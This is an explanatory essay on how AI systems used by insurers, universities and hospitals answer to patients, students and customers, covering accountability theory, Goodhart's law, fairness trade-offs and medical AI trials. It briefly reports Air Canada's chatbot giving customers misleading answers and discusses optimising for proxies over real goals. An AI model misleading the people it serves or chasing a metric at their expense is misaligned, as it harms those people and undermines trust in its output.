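# Accountability of AI systems to patients, students and customers

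## What does it mean for an AI system to answer to the people it affects?

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide whether an insurer pays for a patient's treatment, what grade a student receives and whether a customer who asks for help reaches a member of staff. The developer builds the system, and the deployer, which may be a hospital, an insurer, a university or a company, uses it. The affected people are the patients, students or customers the system helps to make decisions about or for, whether or not they chose it. Accountability concerns what developers and deployers owe these people, and what happens if they fail to provide it.

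In an invented case, a woman of 79 breaks her hip and moves from hospital to a nursing home to learn to walk again. Her insurer uses software that compares her records with those of past patients and forecasts a stay of 17 days. On day 15 she receives a letter saying her cover will end on day 17. She can cross a room with a frame but cannot climb the stairs to her bedroom, and she lives alone. She pays for four more days herself, runs out of money and goes home. The insurer's dashboard for that month looks excellent. Average stays and spending are down, and most patients left within a day of the forecast, because people tend to leave when the payments stop.

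Everyone at the insurer may have acted in good faith. The managers asked for figures, the developer supplied them, and the figures were good. But that doesn't settle whether anyone answered to the woman. To decide that, we need a more exact definition of accountability than the everyday one.

### Explanation, questions, judgement, consequences

Much of the research on accountability for AI borrows its definition from Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he wrote about the European Union, where the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and proposed a narrow meaning. Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An actor can be a person or an organisation,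 and a forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist.

First, the actor must tell the forum what it did, how things turned out and, if something went wrong, why. The developer gives the insurer's managers this information every month. The woman gets a date, but she does not learn which of her records the software used, which past patients it compared her with, or whether anybody considered the stairs.

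The forum must then be able to question the actor and dispute both the information and the conduct. A manager who doubts the forecasts can summon the developer to a meeting. The woman can call a helpline, where an employee reads the letter back to her. The call does not count as account giving in Bovens's sense, which requires a real possibility of debate.

Anyone can judge the software. The managers may conclude that it is poor, and so may the woman, who knows more than they do about her own house. But the managers can withhold payment, demand changes or cancel the contract, whereas her opinion has no consequences for anyone. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences, even if the forum never imposes them, separates accountability from the "non-committal provision of information". Bovens preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often cannot punish but can still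 secure redress, and because bad publicity can also do harm.

By this definition, the developer in the case is accountable, because the managers function as a forum at every stage. But they are the only forum, and Bovens observed that different forums want different information and apply different criteria. Managers who pay for software to control spending will ask about spending, and the stairs would not come up. The woman gets little explanation and only a nominal chance to ask questions, and her judgement has no consequences.

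Real disputes can break down at each of these points in turn. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) traces one in Idaho, where a formula set budgets for people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for those with low incomes. When recipients challenged cuts, the state claimed that the formula was a trade secret, which blocked any explanation. The recipients then argued instead that they had never had a meaningful chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 this won them a court order to replace the formula. Fourteen years into the dispute, the state has still not put the replacement fully into effect.

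Bovens treats transparency as a prerequisite of accountability, since a forum needs information, but publishing a document does not oblige anyone to defend it. So transparency alone would not have been enough in Idaho and would not be enough for the woman.

### Who answers for software

Saying that an AI system answers to patients is shorthand for saying that its developer and deployer answer for it. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, argues that in too many cases people cannot question today's AI or discuss anything with it, let alone sanction it. The point about questions is weaker now that a chatbot will produce a fluent explanation of almost any decision on request, but the chatbot loses nothing if the explanation is false. Only a person or an organisation can be fined, lose a contract or be subject to a court order, and even when a model is retrained or withdrawn, a developer or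 deployer does this at its own expense. Kun therefore has the forum question a responsible party, in the hope that judgement and sanctions will lead to a better system.

Many people treat AI systems as accountable persons, and human-like design makes this easier. *Follow the Norm* (2026) notes that users increasingly do so, although the systems have no moral standing, and lists the habit of crediting AI systems with moral agency among the barriers to accountability.

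Organisations have used this confusion to defend themselves when challenged. Pi and colleagues examined 43 disputes in which people made demands of those responsible for an AI system. Facing a complaint about its chatbot's misleading answers, Air Canada described the chatbot as "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal did not accept this. Workday, whose software screens job applicants, argued that it only supplied a tool and that employers made the hiring decisions. The court rejected the argument, though the discrimination claim itself remains unresolved. UnitedHealth faces a class action over nH Predict, an algorithm that forecasts how long patients will need care, and has stressed that the tool only advises the humans who decide. These disputes all attracted public attention, so they don't show how often organisations respond in this way. They do show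 how easily responsibility shifts from the developer to the deployer, and from the deployer to its staff or its software.

Bovens described an older version of this difficulty as "the problem of many hands". So many people contribute to an organisation's decision that an outsider can seldom work out who did what. Courts often get round this by holding the organisation to account for the collective result without first finding the responsible employee. On this approach, the woman with the broken hip would naturally turn to the insurer, which chose the software, holds her records and sent the letter.

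### Buyers, affected people and the option to leave

Many AI systems affect people who did not buy them. An insurer, for example, buys forecasting software, and the patient bears the consequences of the forecast. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025) makes a related distinction between the principal, who delegates a task, and the forum, which demands justification and passes judgement. The same body can fill both roles, as when a parliament gives ministers their authority and questions them about its use. But a forum need not be the principal, since a court judges people who never worked for it. A patient can therefore have a claim to an account of software she did not commission and has never seen.

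In many markets people don't worry much about such claims, because dissatisfied customers go elsewhere. The economist Albert Hirschman called this "exit" in 1970 and contrasted it with "voice", which means trying to improve an organisation by complaining or proposing a change. When someone leaves, the organisation learns that it has lost them but not why, whereas voice provides reasons. Voice also has more influence when the speaker could leave.

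A shopper stuck with a useless chatbot can usually try another shop. The woman in the nursing home cannot sensibly change insurer between day 15 and day 17, and a new insurer would probably not pay for the days in dispute. A student who objects to a mark in the final year of a degree would have to give up most of the degree to get away from the university's marking system. Patients and students therefore mostly depend on voice, which is weaker without the threat of leaving. It does not always help them if a few others can leave. In Hirschman's example of a declining state school, the parents who care most about quality are the first to move their children to private schools, and the school loses the critics who could have told it what was wrong.

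### Being heard, whatever the result

Voice also has value when people do not get the outcome they want. Psychologists distinguish distributive justice, the perceived fairness of a result, from procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how an authority reached it. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, report that a fair result does more to improve people's satisfaction with the decision, while a fair procedure does more to improve their opinion of the institution behind it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, applies this research to AI. People are more willing to accept a decision, even an unfavourable one, when they have had a say, when the authority seems neutral and respectful, and when it gives reasons they can follow. An accurate system can lack all of these, and the people subject to it may still ask what right it has to decide and who will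 review its decisions.

People might want appeals only because systems make mistakes, or they might also value the procedure itself. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt designed an experiment to separate these motives in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026). They showed 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which of each pair they would rather face. The systems varied at random in who made the decision and in whether they wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. They also varied in whether they offered an explanation, a human assessment from the start, an appeal to a human after rejection, or an independent audit for bias.

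An appeal raised the chance that a job seeker would choose a system by about 16 percentage points, and this effect was nearly the same at the lowest and highest error rates. This suggests that job seekers value appeals for more than correcting errors, since otherwise an appeal should matter most where errors are most common. Involving a human in the decision added about 27 points, roughly as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. A bias audit, which no individual applicant can invoke, added about 7 points.

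These were hypothetical choices by people recruited online, and the appeals took no time or effort. Respondents may also have doubted that an appeal would work in a system that was wrong so often, which would hide an interest in having errors corrected. The result is evidence against the simple version of the sceptic's view, but it doesn't prove that people value a hearing for its own sake. It also comes from job seekers, who can apply elsewhere.

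Earlier experiments that Wang and colleagues cite found that a chance to speak made decisions seem fairer even when it came too late to alter them. This is a danger for affected people, because a deployer could earn goodwill with an appeals process that never changes anything. Abiri warns of "legitimacy-washing" and cites research in China which found that the outward form of law, without independent courts or guaranteed rights, made even online censorship seem more legitimate. People's satisfaction with an appeals process is therefore weak evidence that it works. The number of decisions that change, and whether they change in time, is better evidence.

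### Three remedies

Deployers and lawmakers mostly reach for one of three remedies, which act at different moments.

*Affected-party input* lets patients, students or customers help choose, design, test or oversee a system. It has most of its effect before deployment. Patients who helped test the insurer's software might have asked how it handles people who live alone and sleep upstairs.

In *human review*, a person with the power to change an AI output or decision examines it, either before it takes effect or soon after. A doctor who looked at the woman's file on day 15 could have extended her stay.

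A *complaint route* is a procedure that lets an affected person challenge a decision or report harm. An appeal is a complaint that asks for a different decision. Both come after the decision or harm, and an appeal helps the woman only if she gets an answer before her money runs out.

The complaint route comes closest to accountability as Bovens defines it, because the affected person starts the process and the deployer has to respond. Some laws also give that person a right to an explanation or to a human decision. But an insurer that rules on appeals against itself is both the actor being judged and the forum judging it, and much depends on whether someone independent can review its rulings.

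Human review can happen without the affected person knowing. The reviewer normally works for the deployer and answers to its managers. Wang and colleagues point out that involving a human only nominally does not give applicants a way to challenge a decision.

Bovens would not call input from affected people accountability, because consultation gathers opinions before a decision and lacks the justification, judgement and consequences that come later. Bovens also doubted whether panels of clients and citizens were full forums, since many could neither judge nor sanction. A patients' council that could suspend the software would have the power to sanction. Early input is still valuable, since preventing the letter would have helped the woman more than a good explanation of it. Organisations that expect hard questions later also often change their plans beforehand.

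### The case for metrics

A metric is a number, such as accuracy, savings or calls handled, that managers, regulators or the public use to judge a system or the staff who use it. Often what matters is hard to measure, so people use a proxy, which is a quantity they can measure. For example, analysts may use healthcare cost as a proxy for healthcare need. The insurer's dashboard shows the date a patient leaves as a proxy for recovery.

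Affected people still have good reason to want metrics. Once an organisation keeps records, figures are easy to produce and allow comparison between insurers or between schools. They can also reveal harm that no single complaint would. A student who loses two marks cannot tell that the software deducts two marks from everyone who learned English as a second language. Kun describes how researchers uncover discrimination of this kind by sending pairs of testers who differ in only one respect, such as ethnicity, to the same landlords. A pattern across many visits is harder to explain away than a single refusal.

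People can also use figures to rebut a misleading defence. In Arkansas, an algorithm set the hours of home care for people on Medicaid, and state officials pointed out that some recipients had gained hours. Pi and colleagues note that nearly half had suffered substantial cuts.

Publishing a comparison can have an effect even if few people act on it. School inspectors in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom put their reports online, with benchmarks that let parents compare similar schools. Bovens found little evidence that many parents moved their children or complained as a result, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. The observation is brief and rests on early experience, but it suggests that publishing a well-chosen number can put some of the same pressure on an institution as complaints would, even when the people affected never speak up. Managers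 who answer only for spending have little reason to ask for such numbers, but the insurer could add them to its dashboard. It could show how many patients returned to hospital within a month, how many paid for extra days themselves, and how many won their appeals.

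## Why can a system score well and still serve people badly?

Adding figures to the insurer's dashboard would fix only its omissions. A system can score well and still serve people badly for at least five reasons. The developer may have optimized it for the wrong quantity. Chance errors may make the highest scorers look better than they are. Staff may neglect whatever isn't measured. An average may hide which people are harmed by the mistakes. And the people who choose the metric may profit from leaving it unchanged. These faults often occur together, but they need different repairs.

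### Cost in place of need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. Outsiders can seldom examine it, but *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) draws on the inputs, predictions and outcomes for one widely used product.

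The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict the cost of their care in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored in the top 3%, and prompted doctors to consider it for patients who scored above the 55th percentile. For 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, the researchers compared the scores with actual costs and health.

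The software predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

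The gap arose because $1,801 less a year was spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but the researchers point to other obstacles to care, such as transport, jobs and childcare, and to discrimination and distrust between patients and doctors. An accurate forecast of cost therefore gave a sicker Black patient the same score as a healthier White one.

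To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This would have raised the share of Black patients among automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

In a more practical experiment, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients' data, varying only the label, which is the quantity a model learns to predict. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

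| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made the forecast of spending somewhat worse. All three models performed reasonably well by ordinary standards, so a developer who checked only predictive accuracy would have had no reason to worry about the choice of what to predict. The doctors who saw the scores corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and selecting those the new model predicted to be sickest would have given 26.9%.

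The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias: Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This reduction was measured in a test, not in patients' care. When the paper appeared, the researchers hoped to include improvements in a later version of the product.

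The new label is still a proxy. A chronic condition enters the records only when somebody diagnoses it, and people who see doctors less often get fewer diagnoses, so the corrected model may still underestimate how ill the same patients are. A later study of the case, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, looks at the choice of inputs as well as the label. Inputs can plausibly do harm too. Distance from a specialist, for example, might help a model predict spending, because people who live far away go less often, but it is a poor measure of how ill they are.

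### The highest scores flatter

Even a measure of the right thing can mislead, because every measurement contains some random error. Suppose a university awards scholarships based on one machine-marked essay. A student's score M is the sum of real ability V and an error e from luck with the topic, a bad night's sleep and quirks of the marking software. Let V and e be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

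Ability and error have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of a student's score, or E[V|M] = M/2. Students who score 3 therefore have an average ability of 1.5. If they wrote a second essay with fresh errors, they would average 1.5, and the university might mistake the drop for a decline in ability. More generally, expected ability is the score multiplied by Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(e)), so a noisier measure overstates the ability of the top scorers by more. Error can also change who wins. A student with ability 2 and an error of −1 scores 1, and loses the scholarship to a student with ability 0.5 and an error of 2, who scores 2.5.

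This is a statistical form of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. That wording is too strong for the scholarships, because students with higher scores are still more able on average, and the university does better by choosing them than by drawing lots. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this is the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, using Bayes's rule, which here means halving every score. Halving the scores corrects the university's expectations but doesn't change the ranking, so the same students win.

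Rare but enormous errors are more dangerous than normally distributed ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses what happens as selection by a noisy measure becomes stricter. With normal errors, the link between measure and goal among the top scorers weakens very slowly. When the errors have a heavier tail than the goal, meaning that extreme errors are more common than extreme merit, the top scores can consist largely of error, and further selection can make things worse. The paper gives a rule of thumb for such cases. If measure and goal have a correlation of 0.9, choosing fewer than about the top 49% may be counterproductive, and choosing the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. For example, if a hospital ranked patients by a blood test and misplaced decimal points inflated a few results, those patients would go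 to the top of the list.

Those results mostly assume that the error is unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When the goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, selecting for a high score still raises the goal, even if the two are related. But they also constructed a case in which large errors occur with low values of the goal, so the goal falls towards its minimum as the score rises. Essay marking could work like this if the software rewarded padding and the students with least to say padded most. Errors related to the goal are a realistic worry, since healthcare cost underestimated need most for patients who had trouble getting care. An organisation cannot directly check which case it is in, because it sees only the score, not the goal or the error separately.

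### Effort follows the measure

The metric didn't change how students behaved in the scholarship example, but people usually do respond to being measured. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers who divide their effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever was in the test.

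Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week to divide between drilling for a test (a hours) and teaching pupils to write and argue (b hours). The value to the pupils is √a + √b, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. The school measures only √a. With five hours on each, the metric is 2.24 and the value is 4.47. If the teacher spends all ten hours on drilling, both are 3.16, so the metric rises by 41% while the value falls by 29%.

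Moving one hour from an even split to drilling raises the metric by nearly 10% and lowers the value to pupils by only about half a percent, so a cautious pilot would look like a success. Moving three hours raises the metric by 26% and lowers the value by 5%. The fact that bonuses make people work harder is not much of a defence, because a teacher who only drilled would have to work 20 hours, twice the original total, before the pupils were as well off as they were at the start.

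In one version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the employer can measure the other task well. This depends on workers being willing to do a reasonable amount without a bonus and to split their time as the employer asks, and on the tasks competing for the same attention. If drilling students made it easier to teach them writing, rewarding the drilling would do less harm and might even help. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, where the job allows it.

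When effort shifts toward raising a metric, the shift can be hard to detect because the metric may remain accurate. In a hypothetical from an Education Next article, every school spends three weeks preparing for a test. The scores still track real differences in achievement between schools, but the pupils lose three weeks of lessons. The developer of an AI tutor faces a similar choice between spending its budget on raising practice scores and spending it on helping pupils manage without the tutor.

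Some people go further and corrupt the measure itself. Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more decisions depend on a quantitative indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it should monitor. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who in 1989 gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating. People affected by a system's decisions also have reasons to adapt their behavior. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a proposal to allocate kidneys by how long each patient would live after a transplant. The proposal failed partly because patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of getting one, which gave people with kidney disease a reason to take less care of their health.

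### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

An accuracy rate counts every mistake equally, no matter who is harmed. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests for cover, of which 900 are justified. One system wrongly refuses 50 justified requests, another wrongly approves 50 unjustified ones, and neither makes any other mistakes. Both are 95% accurate, but the first leaves 50 patients without care they were entitled to, while the second makes the insurer pay for 50 treatments it did not have to cover. If the systems are designed to detect unjustified requests, the wrongful refusals are false positives and the wrongful approvals are false negatives.

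Reporting the two kinds of error separately and breaking them down by group are both obvious improvements, but neither shows what to do when the groups' figures conflict. Suppose a university uses software to flag students who are likely to fail, and has two groups of 100 students. In group A 50 students will fail, and in group B 20 will. In each group, the software catches 80% of the students who will fail, and 80% of the students it flags do fail. It treats the groups identically by those two measures, but it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 students in group A who would have passed (20%) and only 4 of the 80 in group B (5%).

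*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) reviews proofs that predictions cannot be equally reliable for two groups and also have equal error rates, except in special cases such as perfect prediction or groups with the same underlying rate. Outside those cases, fixing bugs won't remove the conflict. The best-known dispute concerned COMPAS, a US tool that scores the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates differed by race, and its developer, Northpointe, replied that its scores were equally reliable for each race. Both claims can be true. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters more for each decision, and Wang, Kapoor and colleagues note that developers rarely justify their choice or consult the people it affects.

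### Who gains from the metric

Sometimes the metric measures what the organisation wants, but this conflicts with the interests of the people affected. If an insurer judges forecasting software by savings, the savings may be real, but some may come from leaving patients worse off. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a police force that wants to issue as many speeding tickets as possible, while society wants safer roads. The conflict is stronger when the metric determines somebody's income, as in WISeR, a pilot in traditional Medicare that pays technology companies a share of the spending their reviews prevent.

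One way to tell whether an organisation chose the wrong target by mistake or out of self-interest is to imagine offering it a free, perfect measure of what the affected people need. It would welcome the measure if it had picked a poor proxy by mistake, but if it profited from the proxy, it would find reasons to decline, or would collect the new figure and keep payments tied to the old one.

Real cases are rarely so clear. The manufacturer in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues had a defensible reason to predict cost, since the care programmes existed partly to save money. But when the researchers showed it the consequences, it checked their results and helped look for a better label, which suggests the choice was largely a mistake. The researchers warned that other developers might not do the same.

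### Would better metrics be enough?

A defender of metrics could accept all this and conclude only that organisations should measure better. People who decide without metrics also make mistakes. Even Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, severe critics of predictive software, agree that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased.

The reply is largely right when the fault is a wrong target. In the healthcare case, changing the label removed most of the measured bias without any new statistical technique, and Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that such biases are fixable. Developers can also look for the fault before it harms anyone. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) applies validity theory, which social scientists use to examine whether a measurement supports how people use it. The paper gives developers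 questions to answer about whether a predictive task is legitimate and the data suitable.

Better measurement also reduces chance errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies for the same goal. If the university averaged two essays with independent errors, a student averaging 3 would have an expected ability of 2 instead of 1.5. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the proxies share. Two measures that both depend on how often a patient sees a doctor would underestimate the same patients, and so would their average.

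Adding a measure is only a partial answer when the problem is how people divide their effort. If the school could measure √a + √b, the teacher would have every reason to return to an even split of effort. But parts of a job often go unmeasured because they are hard to measure, and a crude new indicator gives people something else to chase. In the model, weakening the reward can be better than adding another measure. A school could publish test results, or use them to find pupils who need help, without tying teachers' pay to them.

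Better figures on errors show who bears them, which affected people badly need to know, but they don't establish who should. The proposal also doesn't address the problem at all where the organisation gains from the metric. Managers who are accountable only for spending, like those in the invented case, need a regulator or a court to give them a reason to count anything else.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues make a more radical objection, which applies even when a system accurately predicts the right outcome. They criticise "predictive optimization", their term for using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. A prediction does not show what will help. Software may correctly predict that two students will drop out, when one is failing and the other is moving to another city. Extra tutoring might keep the first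 student enrolled but would not help the second. The healthcare programmes relied on a similar assumption, that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most.

Past data can also hide the effect of past care. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues cite a model that predicted a lower risk of returning to hospital for patients with asthma. Their risk was lower because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care, where they got better treatment. If a hospital had relied on the prediction to send these patients home, they would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

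The critics list seven flaws in all, including poor proxies, unreliable predictions, gaming and the lack of any real way to contest a decision. They examined eight systems, among them the Optum software for medical risk and EAB Navigate, which predicts which students will drop out, and found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless the developer can show otherwise. In the abstract of the 2024 version, they make the milder claim that the approach fails on its own terms.

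The evidence is uneven. For a life insurance score, all seven findings rest on research into similar systems or on the critics' own analysis. The critics also picked systems whose decisions have serious consequences, so we can't tell from their results how often predictive software fails in general. Some of the flaws apply to people too, since a doctor who chooses patients for a care programme has to guess who will benefit.

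Their case for moving the burden of proof is stronger. Outsiders now usually have to show that a system does harm, but the developer holds most of the data they need. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias to its cause only because they had unusual access, and by then the software was already affecting millions of patients. The manufacturer could have compared scores with illness in the same way before it sold the product.

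## Does a more accurate medical AI leave patients better off?

In medicine, researchers can test directly whether accurate software helps patients, by randomly choosing which patients get care that uses it. A patient benefits only if the output is correct, a clinician sees it and acts on it, the action helps, and the patient values the result.

If each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, then 59% (0.9⁵) of the patients who could benefit actually do. Halving the software's errors, so that its output is right 95% of the time, raises that share only to 62%. Even that gain could disappear if the new version sends more alerts and clinicians start to ignore them.

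### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, although outsiders had hardly tested it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared Epic's sepsis scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. It mainly measured discrimination, which is how well a model separates patients who develop a condition from those who don't. Researchers usually express this as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than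 guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC in Michigan was 0.63, below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026).

The model caught only 33% of sepsis cases, yet it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Many of the correct alerts came too late to help much, because doctors were already treating the infection. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time. Doctors would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one such patient.

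Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers objected that Epic's definition relied on billing codes alone and was not the one that matters to patients. Epic's model also used antibiotic orders as an input, although a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection.

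Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Its correct warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, depending on the health system.

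But the new version still produced many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of patients with sepsis, staff would receive 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for whole hospital stays but 0.62 for individual scores, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. The lower AUC is closer to what a nurse experiences, since the alerts arrive one at a time. The new version is clearly more accurate than the first, but Wong, Currey and colleagues did not design their study to test whether it saves lives.

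### Good advice that clinicians don't follow

Clinicians may also stop using a tool. In a trial of an AI stethoscope described by the statistics blog StatsChat (2026), use declined over time, and clinicians said the device was hard to fit into their work. Patients examined with the stethoscope were 2.3 times as likely to have heart failure detected as apparently similar patients in the control group. This comparison was no longer randomized, and clinicians may have used the device when they already suspected a heart problem. According to StatsChat, the result depends on how well the researchers matched the two groups.

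*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics that measured what happened to patients as well as what clinicians did. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most patients at these clinics. The researchers randomly gave 52 of 103 officers a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which read the officer's notes during each visit and advised on diagnosis and treatment.

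Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits gave better ratings to the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of officers with the tool. The tool also reduced spending on antibiotics by about 15 cents per patient, while the model cost about 4 cents to run. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may have a modest benefit but is unlikely to have a large one. Patients in the two groups were equally satisfied.

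Some of the potential benefit was probably lost because officers often did not fully follow the advice. The experts examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious alert, and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92%. The officers followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts thought their response unjustified in 72%. But following all the advice might not have changed the main result much, because treatment succeeded for 98% of patients without the tool.

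Leaving out the clinician doesn't solve the problem. In a randomised trial led by the Oxford Internet Institute, people who used AI to decide what to do about medical symptoms made no better decisions than people who used other methods, such as an internet search, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026).

### Faster reports, the same wait

Sometimes clinicians do act on the output, but the rest of the health service cannot keep up. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports LungIMPACT, a trial of 93,326 chest X-rays at five English hospital trusts. AI software analysed the X-rays throughout the trial, and on randomly chosen days it also moved those that looked abnormal up the radiologists' reading queue.

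| Median time from X-ray | AI set the order | Usual order |
|---|---|---|
| To the radiologist's report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant, and cancers were no less advanced at diagnosis. A hospital that judged the software by reporting time would have recorded an improvement of more than a quarter, even though patients would have waited as long as before.

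"The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," Woznitza said in UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* (2026). National guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 patients in the whole trial had one that soon. In an earlier study by members of the same team, radiographers read X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious results for a CT scan the same day. This cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32.

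The trial tested whether AI should set the order of the queue, not whether it could help radiologists notice more cancers. For 53 people who turned out to have lung cancer, the software had marked the X-ray as abnormal and the radiologist had not. They waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when the radiologist had also marked it as abnormal. These cases would have been hard to pick out at the time, because the software's findings differed from the radiologists' on 30% of all X-rays. When experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements, they found nothing that needed action in 21,511.

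### More cancers found at screening

The best evidence that AI can help patients while also saving work comes from breast screening in Sweden. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, with suspicious areas highlighted on the image.

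*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. With AI, they did 44% fewer readings and raised about the same number of false alarms.

Finding more breast cancers does not necessarily help women, because some grow so slowly that they would never cause problems, and treating those does only harm. A better measure of benefit is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. These cancers are often aggressive. If AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers.

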